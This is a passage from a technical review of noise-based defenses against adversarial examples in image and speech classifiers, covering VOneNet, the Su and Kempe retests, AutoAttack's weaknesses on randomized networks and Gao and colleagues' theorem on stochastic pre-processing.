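In the hearing model, averaging the gradient over more than eight draws did not strengthen the attack, so sampling error in the gradient probably explains little of the gain from noise at test time. VOneNet's designers looked for a stronger attack on 500 images at 1/255, varying the step size and using up to 128 draws. This lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy from about 29% to 26%, and running the attack for up to 1,000 steps removed only another half a percentage point. ResNet50's accuracy was below 1%. Most of the gain from noise at test time therefore more likely comes from blurring or familiar input than from an artifact, although a different kind of attack on the noisy network might still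 do better.

### Overlapping clouds of responses

A layer's response to a clip is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. If a noisy network processes the same clip many times, the noise scatters these points into a cloud around the noise-free response. An adversarial perturbation moves the cloud. If the move is small compared with the cloud's width, many responses to the altered clip could also have come from the original. The network has learned to classify such responses correctly, so it will often classify the altered clip correctly too.

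Dapello and colleagues tested this explanation with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary best separating two groups of points. The first group contained responses to one unaltered image or clip under different noise draws. The second contained noisy responses to many adversarial versions of it, made with FGSM from random starting points. They trained the classifier on 80% of the points and tested it on the rest. An overlap score of 1 meant the classifier did no better than guessing, and 0 meant it made no errors.

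At small budgets, the two clouds overlapped heavily in the hearing model, in VOneResNet50 and in a small VOneNet for CIFAR-10. As the budget grew, the classifier separated them more easily, and the networks' robust accuracy fell. More noise made the clouds harder to separate. In the CIFAR-10 network, overlap also increased with noise on a second measure, based on the distances between pairs of responses, both immediately after the noise was added and in later layers.

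For two round Gaussian clouds of standard deviation σ whose centers are a distance D apart, the best flat boundary misclassifies a share Φ(−D/2σ) of the points. The overlap score is twice this share, because guessing would be wrong half the time:

| Distance between the centers | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.92 |
| σ | 0.62 |
| 2σ | 0.32 |
| 4σ | 0.05 |

However, the measured overlap probably exaggerates how well the noise hides a perturbation from the rest of the network. To keep the computation manageable, Dapello and colleagues randomly compressed the responses of the two larger networks to 5,000 dimensions. Random compression leaves independent noise equally strong in each remaining dimension but removes most of the distance between the centers of the clouds. Relative to the noise, that distance shrinks about fourfold for the 82,000 values of the cochleagram and about eighteenfold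 for the 1.6 million units of the VOneBlock, where clouds that are really 18σ apart would look only 1σ apart. The later layers of the network receive the responses of all the units, so they may detect a shift that the classifier misses.

FGSM is also a weak attack, and the team used a single noise draw for each gradient because they wanted varied examples rather than the most harmful ones. The overlap test therefore supports the idea that noise hides small perturbations, but it does not show how large a perturbation noise can hide. Le Thi Nguyet (2021), a member of the team, found in the thesis *Investigating the Role of Biological Constraints in Adversarial Robustness* that networks' internal responses to adversarial examples still carry a significant amount of information about the correct class, so the perturbations do not erase the information that a network needs.

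### How later layers shrink the clouds

Dapello and colleagues also measured manifold capacity, which describes how easily a flat boundary can separate many clouds. Suppose a layer has N units and there are P clouds, each assigned at random to one of two groups. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can separate the groups for most assignments. Without noise, each cloud is a single point and the capacity is 2, so a flat boundary can separate about 2,000 points in a layer of 1,000 units. Wider clouds lower the capacity.

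The table gives the capacity for clouds of responses to unaltered images or clips:

| Network | Immediately after the noise | Last layer before classification |
|---|---|---|
| Any network without noise | 2 | 2 |
| VOneResNet50, Poisson-like noise | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| VOneResNet50, Gaussian noise | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| StochCochResNet50, Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The later layers remove much of the noise, but not all of it. If they had learned to remove it completely, the capacity would return to 2 and the noise would no longer protect the network at test time. The Poisson-like version of VOneResNet50 had about half the capacity of the Gaussian version after the noise stage, which suggests that its noise was stronger. Stronger noise could explain why it was slightly more robust, without any special benefit from Poisson statistics.

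The team then measured the capacity for clouds of adversarial examples and divided it by the capacity for unaltered inputs. For small perturbations, this ratio stayed close to 1 in networks with noise, while it fell in an ordinary ResNet50. Dapello and colleagues interpret this as stability, since the attack did not spread the responses any further than the noise already had. But the clouds in a noisy network are already wide, so a small extra shift can hardly change the ratio, even if it is in the one direction that changes the label.

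The hearing model with its noise off provides clearer evidence. In the late layers, its clouds of adversarial examples had a similar capacity to those of the adversarially trained network, which keeps responses to slightly different inputs close together. With the noise on, the capacity was much lower, as in VOneResNet50. Training with noise seems to have taught the network to suppress small disturbances, while noise at test time protects it by masking what remains of them.

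### The best amount of noise

For the sweep on images, Dapello and colleagues used the small CIFAR-10 network, which combines a reduced VOneBlock with a classifier similar to an 18-layer ResNet. The VOneBlock had 64 channels instead of 512, and its filters were half the original size. They added Gaussian noise and trained and tested a separate network at each level, from σ = 0.01 to σ = 10. The average activation before the noise was 0.42, so the noise ranged from about a fortieth of the average signal to more than 20 times the average signal. The attack took 64 steps of ε/32 and averaged the gradients from 64 noise draws at each step, for a total of 4,096 gradients per image.

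Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at an intermediate noise level. Speech recognition followed the same pattern across noise levels from σ = 0.03125 to σ = 0.5, each twice the previous one. Robust accuracy was highest at σ = 0.125, both at the main budget and on average over all budgets. With enough additional noise, the network could not recognize words at all.

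Dapello and colleagues explain the peak by two kinds of overlap, both of which increase with the noise. Overlap between the clean and adversarial clouds for a single image helps the network, while overlap between the clouds for different classes, such as cats and dogs, makes the classes harder to tell apart. At low noise levels, the classes are far enough apart that more noise does little harm, but at high levels their clouds overlap and accuracy falls with or without an attack. The measurements fit this account, because the clouds for whole classes grew wider and their capacity fell as the noise increased.

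A simple example produces the same curve. Suppose a single unit is right when its input is above zero. Half the images put the input at 3 and the other half at 1, and an attacker can lower it by 1.2. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and one draw per image, the unit scores as follows:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 69% |
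| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 65% | 56% |

The attack pushes the weaker half of the images just below zero, where noise can make the unit right, and leaves the stronger half above zero, where noise can only cause errors. Moderate noise corrects many errors on the weaker images and causes few on the stronger ones. The attack in this example is perfect and the unit learns nothing from the noise, so blurring alone can produce a peak in accuracy. A majority vote over enough draws would again cancel the effect of the noise. In the real sweeps, training at each noise level also changed the weights.

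The attack settings may also have affected the curves. The number of draws stayed the same at every noise level, although stronger noise usually makes gradients less reliable. For the hearing model, the team reported checking only at σ = 0.125 that eight draws were enough. At higher levels, the attack may have been too weak, making the robust accuracy look too high. A stronger attack could lower the right side of the curve and move the peak toward less noise, but it would not remove the decline at high noise.

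At the peak for speech, the average value of the cochleagram was 1.11 times the standard deviation of the noise. Dapello and colleagues note that this is close to the ratio of 1 they chose for the Gaussian VOneResNet50. The agreement is suggestive but imprecise, because the neighboring noise levels had ratios of 2.22 and 0.56 and the true peak could lie anywhere between them. The average is also a crude measure of the signal in the image networks, where many units are silent and the active ones are well above the average.

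### Poisson-like noise at different levels

The team repeated the CIFAR-10 sweep with Poisson-like noise, scaling its variance by a ratio r so that a unit with activation z received noise of variance r·z. Robust accuracy rose as r increased from low values and then leveled off, without the decline that high levels of Gaussian noise had caused. Performance depended less on the noise level than it had with Gaussian noise.

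Dapello and colleagues suggest that this is because Poisson-like noise scales with each unit's activity, while Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere. A silent unit stays silent however large r becomes, so the pattern of active and silent units can still help to distinguish the classes. Gaussian noise at σ = 10 obscures that pattern because it affects both kinds of unit.

The two sweeps also use different scales. The Gaussian sweep increased the standard deviation a thousandfold. In the Poisson sweep, r measures variance, so a sixteenfold increase in r only quadruples the standard deviation. The Poisson results may look stable partly because the sweep covered a narrower range and stopped before the noise became overwhelming.

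Poisson-like noise also makes the attacker's task harder as r grows, because the random factor in the gradient becomes

1 + ξ·√r / (2√z)

where ξ is a standard normal draw. For a unit with an activation of 0.1, averaging over 64 draws almost never gives this factor the wrong sign at r = 1, but does so about 10% of the time at r = 16. With Gaussian noise, the factor is always exactly 1, because the noise does not depend on the activation. Misleading gradients could therefore hide some decline in robust accuracy at high values of r, and an evaluator would need to increase the number of draws along with the noise to find out.

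## VOneNet retested on CIFAR-10 at standard attack strength

VOneNet's best results were against attacks that changed each pixel by no more than one brightness step out of 255. Su and Kempe repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with that dataset's usual budget of 8/255. Noise still raised robust accuracy, but only to about the level of random guessing. When Su and Kempe replaced the V1 model with a mathematical transform not based on neural recordings, robust accuracy under PGD more than doubled.

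### A three-layer network at 8/255

The test used a small network with three convolutional layers and a linear output layer. Su and Kempe replaced the first layer with a VOneBlock of 512 channels and trained the rest with the noise on. They attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD at a step size of 2/255, averaging 10 gradients per step (EOT), or 200 per image. They also ran the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which computes up to 4,000 gradients per image by default.

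| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neuronal noise | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary first layer, adversarial training | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Su and Kempe use "neuronal noise" to mean the VOneBlock's Poisson-like noise, including its scaling to the spike counts of V1 neurons. The noise raised accuracy under PGD by 8.6 points, to 9.5%, and lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points. Su and Kempe point out that 9.5% is below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten labels at random. No attack can lower that 10%, because random guesses don't depend on the image. The adversarially trained network had almost the same clean accuracy as the noisy V1 model and was more than three times as accurate under PGD.

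This agrees with the ImageNet results, where VOneNet's advantage almost disappeared at 4/255. But the small network may not have been a fair test of the V1 model. Su and Kempe report using the VOneBlock's default settings, whereas Dapello and colleagues halved the size of the filters for CIFAR-10's small images. Even without noise, the Gabor filters gave lower clean accuracy than fixed filters with random weights, which reached 68.7%. A VOneBlock better suited to small images might therefore do better with and without an attack.

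### Why AutoAttack was weaker than PGD

AutoAttack left the noisy V1 model with almost three times as much accuracy as PGD did. Judged by AutoAttack alone, VOneNet would seem slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network. Su and Kempe tested 14 noisy networks with three types of front end, and AutoAttack left all of them with more accuracy than FGSM, which takes only a single step. AutoAttack worked as expected on their four networks without noise, where it always left less accuracy than PGD.

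PGD found permitted changes that reduced accuracy to 9.5%, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 9.5%, and the 27.6% figure overstates it.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found the same problem in a network that alters each picture at random before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD with EOT left 33.8% accuracy, while the standard version of AutoAttack with 10 gradient draws left 61.1%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AutoAttack's version for randomized models lowered accuracy only from 89.0% to 88.6%. They explain that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image once the network misclassifies it, to save time. This works for a network without noise, but a noisy network may have misclassified the image only because of one random draw.

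The code of Torchattacks, a library of adversarial attacks, shows how far this can go. Its implementation of AutoAttack's main component, Auto-PGD, first classifies each clean image once. If the answer is wrong, it returns the image without attacking it. Suppose p is the chance that the network classifies a given clean image correctly on one draw. The share of images that the network gets wrong on the first draw and right on a later one is the average of

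p(1 − p)

over the test set. For a network with 58.7% clean accuracy, this share could be anywhere from zero, if each image always gets the same answer, to 24%, if every image has the same p. Unattacked images alone could thus account for much of the 18-point gap between AutoAttack and PGD, if Su and Kempe used similar code and scored the images with fresh noise.

Some of their other results fit this explanation. They tested V1 models with weak Gaussian noise, and PGD reduced the accuracy of these models to almost zero. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.10 to 0.35, accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily from 4.0% to 7.2%, but accuracy under PGD did not rise with the noise. More noise makes a model's answers less consistent from draw to draw, so more images would escape in this way.

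Noise can also misdirect the attack's search. In Croce and Hein's description, Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The Torchattacks version averages the gradient over several noise draws but takes the loss from the last draw alone. When noise dominates the loss, about half the steps appear to raise it, so the step size shrinks at nearly every check. The search also returns to an image that may have had the highest loss only by chance. Even if the average loss did not change in the first 22 steps, the highest recorded value would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. A better image found later could easily have a lower recorded loss, and the attack would then discard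 it.

Croce and Hein concluded from nine tests that AutoAttack was suitable for randomized defenses. However, six of the tests used variants of a single network whose randomness had little influence. For those six, Croce and Hein attacked one variant without averaging gradients and reused the altered images on the others. They also left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks because its altered images end up so close to the boundary between classes that a small variation in the network would probably undo the effect. An attack that stops as soon as one random draw of the network gives a wrong answer has a similar weakness.

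Auto-PGD can still work against a randomized defense if its settings are changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an adapted attack on the multi-resolution ensemble, based on Auto-PGD, that was far stronger than AutoAttack. The attack averaged 100 gradients per step, targeted every image including those already misclassified, and started from adversarial examples made on another model.

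### How tight the PGD figure is

Su and Kempe report results for only one PGD attack length and one number of draws. Their 9.5% is therefore a valid upper bound, but the paper doesn't show how much further a longer attack or more averaging would lower it.

Results from similar networks suggest that 10 draws may have been enough. Dapello and colleagues found no significant gain beyond eight draws on ImageNet, and *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports none beyond 10 for several randomized defenses on CIFAR-10. Those defenses do not include the VOneBlock, and neither study tested Su and Kempe's network, which could have needed more.

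The number of steps is a greater concern. Sitawarin and colleagues' strongest attack took more than 1,000 steps to level off. On Imagenette, it reduced accuracy to 6.3%, while PGD with EOT reduced it only to 70.8%. The difference on CIFAR-10 was only about four points. The Imagenette result shows that averaging gradients over a limited number of steps can miss most of the adversarial examples in a randomized network. These figures can't be used to predict the result of a longer attack on VOneNet, because the random image changes they tested may disturb gradients more than noise in a V1 model does.

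A stronger attack would hardly change the conclusion for VOneNet, because its accuracy under attack is already no better than guessing. The missing checks matter more for the wavelet network, which was much more accurate under the same PGD attack.

### The same noise after random filters

To test whether the noise works without the V1 filters, Su and Kempe replaced them with fixed random filters. With neuronal noise, this network had 68.3% clean accuracy but only 0.1% under PGD. They conclude that noise alone is not enough and that the VOneBlock's components work only in combination. This is consistent with earlier experiments in which noise after ordinary learned filters gave less protection.

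The comparison changes more than the shape of the filters, though. Neuronal noise lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points after the Gabor filters but by only 0.4 points after the random ones, so it probably disturbed the network with random filters much less. The random filters may have produced stronger activations, or the later layers may have averaged out the noise more easily. Su and Kempe did not adjust the noise to equalize the disturbance. Their result shows that this amount of noise fails after these random filters, but more noise might have helped.

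Without noise, the network with random filters had 2.4% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. PGD was weaker, perhaps because the network was so confident that its loss became nearly flat. An evaluator who can't tell in advance which attack will fail has to run both and use the lower accuracy.

### Wavelets in place of a model of V1

A wavelet is a short burst of waves, much like a Gabor filter. The scattering transform, a method from mathematics that Su and Kempe use as their new front end, applies wavelets of several sizes and orientations and discards the exact position of the pattern each one detects. It produces three types of output:

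local average: x ∗ φ

one wavelet: |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

two wavelets in succession: ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

Here x is one color channel of the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ averages over a small neighborhood, and ∗ means sliding a filter across the image. The absolute value makes the output depend on a pattern's strength and not on where its light and dark stripes fall, as in the VOneBlock's complex cells. With wavelets of two sizes and eight orientations, the transform has one output of the first type, 16 of the second and 64 of the third. This gives 81 outputs per color and 243 in total, the number of channels in Su and Kempe's network. Each output is a grid of 8 × 8 positions.

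The transform learns nothing from the training images. Su and Kempe added Gaussian noise to its outputs and tuned only the amount:

| Noise after the wavelets | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard deviation 0.10 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Standard deviation 0.15 | 50.8% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Standard deviation 0.20 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
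| Standard deviation 0.35 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 33.5% |

The wavelets alone gave no robustness. As the noise increased, accuracy under PGD rose to a peak and then fell, as it had when Dapello and colleagues varied the Gaussian noise in their own CIFAR-10 network.

At a standard deviation of 0.15, the noise raised accuracy under PGD by 24.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 25.6. Raising the standard deviation to 0.20 added less than one point under attack and lowered clean accuracy by nearly five more. By comparison, Bunzel found that adversarial training at this budget lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points.

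AutoAttack again gives the wrong impression of how the defenses compare. Under it, the wavelet network seems far more robust than the adversarially trained one, scoring 41.4% against 26.2%. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network leads by 31.5% to 24.0%, and it is also more accurate on clean images. Its lead narrows to 26.2% against 24.0% if each network is judged by its lowest score under any attack. But the 26.2% comes from a version of AutoAttack that works properly on the adversarially trained network, while the only attack that could compute useful gradients for the wavelet network ran for just 20 steps. Su and Kempe also did not attack the wavelet network with its noise switched off, so it is unclear how much of the 24.0% comes from what it learned in training.

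The same noise affected the two front ends very differently. At a standard deviation of 0.15, Gaussian noise lowered the V1 model's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points and gave it no protection. One likely reason is that the VOneBlock produces about 524,000 noisy values (512 × 32 × 32), while the wavelet transform produces only about 15,600. With more independent samples of the noise, the later layers of the V1 model can average much more of it away. The wavelet outputs may also be smaller than the VOneBlock's activations, which would make the noise stronger relative to the signal.

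### The kind of noise and the amount

Su and Kempe conclude that the V1 model seems to need noise in its neuronal form, both the dependence on activation and the scaling to spike counts. They base this on a comparison of several types of noise after the Gabor filters:

| Noise in the V1 model | Standard deviation in one unit | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronal | 0.76 or more | 58.7% | 9.5% |
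| Variance equal to the activation | 0 if silent, 1 at an activation of 1 | 63.4% | 0.7% |
| Gaussian | 0.35 | 63.0% | under 0.1% |
| Gaussian | 0.20 | 63.8% | under 0.1% |
| Gaussian | 0.15 | 64.1% | under 0.1% |
| Gaussian | 0.10 | 63.9% | under 0.1% |

The two types of noise in the comparison also differ in amount. Neuronal noise has a standard deviation of 0.76 even in a silent unit, more than twice that of the strongest Gaussian noise in the table. The difference is larger for active units. Dapello, Marques and colleagues scaled the VOneBlock so that its units averaged 0.324 spikes in response to pictures, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 1.6. If the units were similarly active on CIFAR-10, neuronal noise had about 22 times the variance of the strongest Gaussian noise. Neuronal noise also lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with at most 1.4 for Gaussian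 noise, which again suggests a large difference in amount.

The scaling to spike counts has a similar confound. For a positive activation z, the two kinds of activity-dependent noise have these variances:

neuronal: 2.86z + 0.57

without the scaling: z

Removing the scaling therefore cuts the noise to about a third or less in every unit and eliminates it in inactive ones. Accuracy under PGD fell from 9.5% to 0.7%, but the reduction in noise alone might have caused this.

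Gaussian and neuronal noise gave almost the same robustness in the better-matched ImageNet comparison by Dapello and colleagues, where the Gaussian noise was as large as the average activation. Matching the noise this way in Su and Kempe's network would have required a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, twice the highest they tested, if its activations were similar to those on ImageNet. The ImageNet result makes it doubtful that neuronal noise is indispensable, but it comes from a larger network and mostly from smaller perturbations. Settling the question at 8/255 would require testing Gaussian noise with standard deviations of about 0.7 to 2 in the same small network.

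In Su and Kempe's wavelet results, the two kinds of noise are more closely matched on clean accuracy. With noise whose variance equaled the activation, the network had 58.6% clean accuracy and 4.1% accuracy under PGD. With constant Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10, it had 56.3% clean accuracy and 20.7% under PGD, about five times as much robust accuracy.

This may be because the activity-dependent noise fell mostly on large outputs. Any output below 0.01 gets less noise from it than from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Outputs that respond to fine detail are usually small, while those that carry average brightness are large. Activity-dependent noise would then mainly obscure brightness, which the network needs on clean images, and let the attacker's fine patterns reach later layers with little noise.

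## Random changes to the input: when learning to ignore noise removes the protection

Some defenses randomly change the image before the network classifies it, by rotating, cropping, rescaling or blurring it, or by adding noise to its pixels. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that these defenses fail in one of two ways. If the changes are mild, an ordinary attack succeeds without averaging over them. If they are strong, the network must learn to ignore them to classify clean images correctly, and the better it ignores them, the less they protect it. The second argument might also apply to VOneNet and the noisy hearing model, because their designers trained them with the noise on.

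### Breaking random defenses with one draw per step

Athalye and colleagues, and others after them, had broken many random defenses with PGD and EOT. Gao and colleagues reran five of these attacks with a single noise draw per step, changing only the size and number of the steps:

| Defense | Published attack (steps × draws) | Success | Steps with one draw | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over random crops of the image | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
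| Random rescaling and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Layers that keep only their largest activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise test that detects adversarial examples | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The new attacks never computed more gradients than the published ones, and in four cases they computed far fewer. For the random crops, Gao and colleagues made the steps a hundred times smaller. They say plain PGD succeeds because any long attack averages across its steps.

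Only the first two defenses in the table classify a randomly altered image. The fourth has no randomness, but its original attackers averaged gradients over random points near the image because the network's output changes abruptly. The result for SAP is doubtful because Gao and colleagues reran the 2018 attack code, and Dhillon and Carlini had found that this code contained a faulty version of SAP. Unless Gao's group used a corrected copy, their result doesn't apply to SAP as its designers built it.

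A separate test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures avoids these problems. The defense rotated each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 gradients per image, PGD succeeded every time, whether it took 50 steps with one random rotation per step or 10 steps with five. In targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, both versions succeeded 99.0% of the time.

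### When averaging helps

Averaging made a difference when the noise was much stronger. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained on pictures with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The noise had a standard deviation of about 64 or 128 brightness levels (0.25 or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels. The attack aimed for a specific wrong label, and the networks classified each picture by a majority vote over 500 noise draws.

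At σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. Even at σ = 0.5, which is very strong noise, averaging over several draws added only 5.5 points for the same computation. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded 34.8% of the time when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each, and 40.3% when it took 100 steps with 10 draws each.

Gao and colleagues tried several step sizes for each attack and kept the best. They report in the appendix that plain PGD worked better with small steps, while PGD with EOT needed larger ones. They suggest that an averaged gradient is reliable enough to justify a larger step. An evaluator who averages over more draws without adjusting the step size may therefore wrongly conclude that averaging doesn't help.

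### A one-dimensional example

To explain why strong noise also fails, Gao and colleagues use a problem with two equally common classes, labeled −1 and +1. The input x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with the label as its mean and a variance of 1. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. An attacker can shift x by up to ε and always moves it toward the other class. No attack within this limit can do better, so hidden gradients don't affect the results.

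The defense adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The noise shifts every input up by 1 on average, so a classifier that still divides the classes at zero makes many errors. Refitting it to noisy inputs moves the dividing point to 1. It then has

clean accuracy: Φ(1/√(1 + σ²))

accuracy under attack: Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these results:

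| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not refitted | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, refitted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, refitted, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy (the last column). By that measure, noise helps a little even after refitting. But the refitted classifier is less accurate than the one without noise, both on clean inputs and under attack.

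The ratio of attacked to clean accuracy makes noise look more protective than it is, because the attacker can't take away correct answers that the noise has already removed on clean inputs. A coin toss, which ignores the input, would score 100%. With σ = 10, the refitted classifier is right on 54.0% of clean inputs and 52.0% of attacked ones, a ratio of 96.3%.

A majority vote over many draws of the noise removes both its harm and its apparent benefit. Once the classifier has been refitted, the noise is as likely to push an input up as down, so the most frequent answer is the sign of x. The original classifier gives the same answer, so the vote has the same accuracy as that classifier on clean and attacked inputs.

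### The theorem and its measure of robustness

The theorem generalizes this example to any dividing point k. Gao and colleagues define the rate of invariance as the chance that the noisy classifier agrees with the noise-free one:

R(k) = Pr[sign(x + θ − k) = sign(x)]

As k approaches 1 from either side, R(k) and clean accuracy both rise, and the share of correct answers that survive the attack falls. A majority vote then raises R to 1 and lowers that share to the level without noise. With σ = 1, the noisy classifier agrees with the noise-free one on 75% of inputs before refitting, 82% after refitting and 100% with the majority vote.

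The proof sets ε to 1, which makes the result less informative than it sounds. An attack of that size moves the center of each class exactly to the boundary, so accuracy under attack is 50% for every value of k, with or without a vote. The surviving share is therefore

0.5 / clean accuracy

and it has to fall whenever clean accuracy rises. It goes from 70.4% before refitting to 65.8% after refitting and 59.4% with the vote, although the total number of errors under attack stays the same.

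Ordinary robust accuracy, by contrast, can rise or fall as the classifier becomes more invariant, depending on the strength of the attack. At ε = 0.5, it rises from 60.9% to 63.8% and then 69.1%. At ε = 1.5, it falls from 39.1% to 36.2% and then 30.9%, as Gao and colleagues' argument implies. The second case is closer to real image classifiers, since attacks at 8/255 usually reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

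In this example, noise can only move accuracy toward 50%, the level of random guessing, so it helps when the attack has pushed accuracy below that level and hurts otherwise. Larger gains are possible when some inputs lie far from the boundary and others close to it, as in the earlier example of a single noisy unit.

### Training networks to ignore the noise

Gao and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in real networks. They took an Imagenette classifier with 96.9% clean accuracy and altered its input with up to six random operations, including blurring, swirling and pixel noise. They attacked the classifier before and after training it for 30 epochs on images altered the same way. The training brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the attack then succeeded nearly every time. Much of the protection disappeared before the network had regained most of its accuracy.

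Pixel noise alone produced a similar pattern. At σ = 0.3 or above, an attack aimed at a particular label almost never worked before training but worked much more often afterward.

These attacks used 200 steps with one draw each, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues argue that a strong attack isn't needed because they ran the same attack before and after training. But they also found that training on noisy images makes the gradients smoother. The attack may therefore have become better at finding adversarial examples while their number stayed the same. If so, some of the lost protection was only gradient obfuscation.

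A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 reduces this problem by averaging 20 draws at each of 100 steps. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and aimed for one fixed label:

| Noise in the pixels (σ) | Clean accuracy before training on noise | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
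| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Training made the attack more successful at every noise level. But the protection it removed was of little use, because at σ = 0.5 and above the untrained networks did barely better than guessing among ten labels. The noise probably obscured the image along with the attacker's changes.

The trained networks also became harder to attack as the noise increased, with the attack success rate falling from 63.1% to 12.3%. Part of this drop may come from how success was measured, because an attack that misses its chosen label can still cause a different error. But if training had done nothing except make the networks ignore the noise completely, more noise should not have made them harder to attack. Either they still responded to the noise, or training had changed which features they relied on.

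### What else a network can learn from noise

The classifier in the theorem has one feature, so refitting can only move the dividing point. A network with several features can also change how much weight it gives each one.

Suppose a linear classifier uses two independent features. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature is more reliable, but an attacker who can move each feature by 0.2 can reverse it. The best weight for a feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. If training adds noise of variance 1 to both features, the best weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, and the fragile feature hardly counts. With the noise off during testing, the two classifiers score as follows:

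| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| With noise | 84.6% | 78.2% |

For the second classifier, a majority vote over many noisy draws gives the same results as switching the noise off, so the vote is completely invariant to the noise. This classifier is still far more robust than the first because training with noise changed its weights. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares classifiers that all rely on the same feature.

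Whether real networks learn this way seems to depend on where the noise enters. Training with noisy pixels improved robustness little in the earlier experiments, but VOneResNet50 and the hearing model, which add noise after their first filters, kept part of their added robustness when the noise was turned off. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusions to random changes to the input, although they expect them to extend to random defenses in general. The results with the noise off are evidence against extending those conclusions to everything a network learns from internal noise.

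The theorem may apply better to the rest of the gain, which appears only when the noise is on and later layers don't remove it completely.

Gao and colleagues make a similar prediction about diffusion models that add noise to a picture and then remove it. They expect perfect denoising to restore the original network along with its weaknesses, but a full test required too much computation. Liu and Wei later measured 23.7% robust accuracy for such a defense with its noise held fixed. This was much lower than with fresh noise but well above zero. The denoising may remove part of the attacker's change along with the noise, an effect the theorem doesn't cover.

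### Attackers with a limited number of queries

In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary for general readers, Gao and colleagues describe one setting where random defenses do make attacks harder. The attacker has no access to the network's weights and can only submit a limited number of images and read the scores the network gives each class. Such an attacker typically makes a small random change to an image, checks whether the correct class's score has fallen relative to the other classes' scores, and keeps the change if it has.

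Noise makes this check unreliable. Suppose the score for the correct class has noise of standard deviation s, and a change truly lowers the score by d. If the attacker averages k queries before the change and k after it, they judge it correctly with probability

Φ(d√k / (s√2))

For d = 0.2s, this probability is 56% with one query on each side, 67% with 10 and 92% with 100. Very weak noise can have a large effect because this attacker gets only one comparison, whereas a white-box attacker facing the same noise gets a direction for every pixel from each gradient.

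*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested pixel noise on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly without it. The pictures were attacked using Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and up to 2,500 queries per picture. An undefended WideResNet-50 kept 1.6% accuracy under attack. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) raised this to 46.4%, and doubling the noise raised it to 53.3%. On clean pictures, the two noise levels lowered accuracy to 97.4% and 95.8%, respectively.

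Fu and colleagues also tried three modified attacks, which sometimes accepted a change that seemed to make the attack worse. Against the noisy network, these hardly improved on the standard attack. But none of them averaged repeated queries, the obvious way to deal with noise.

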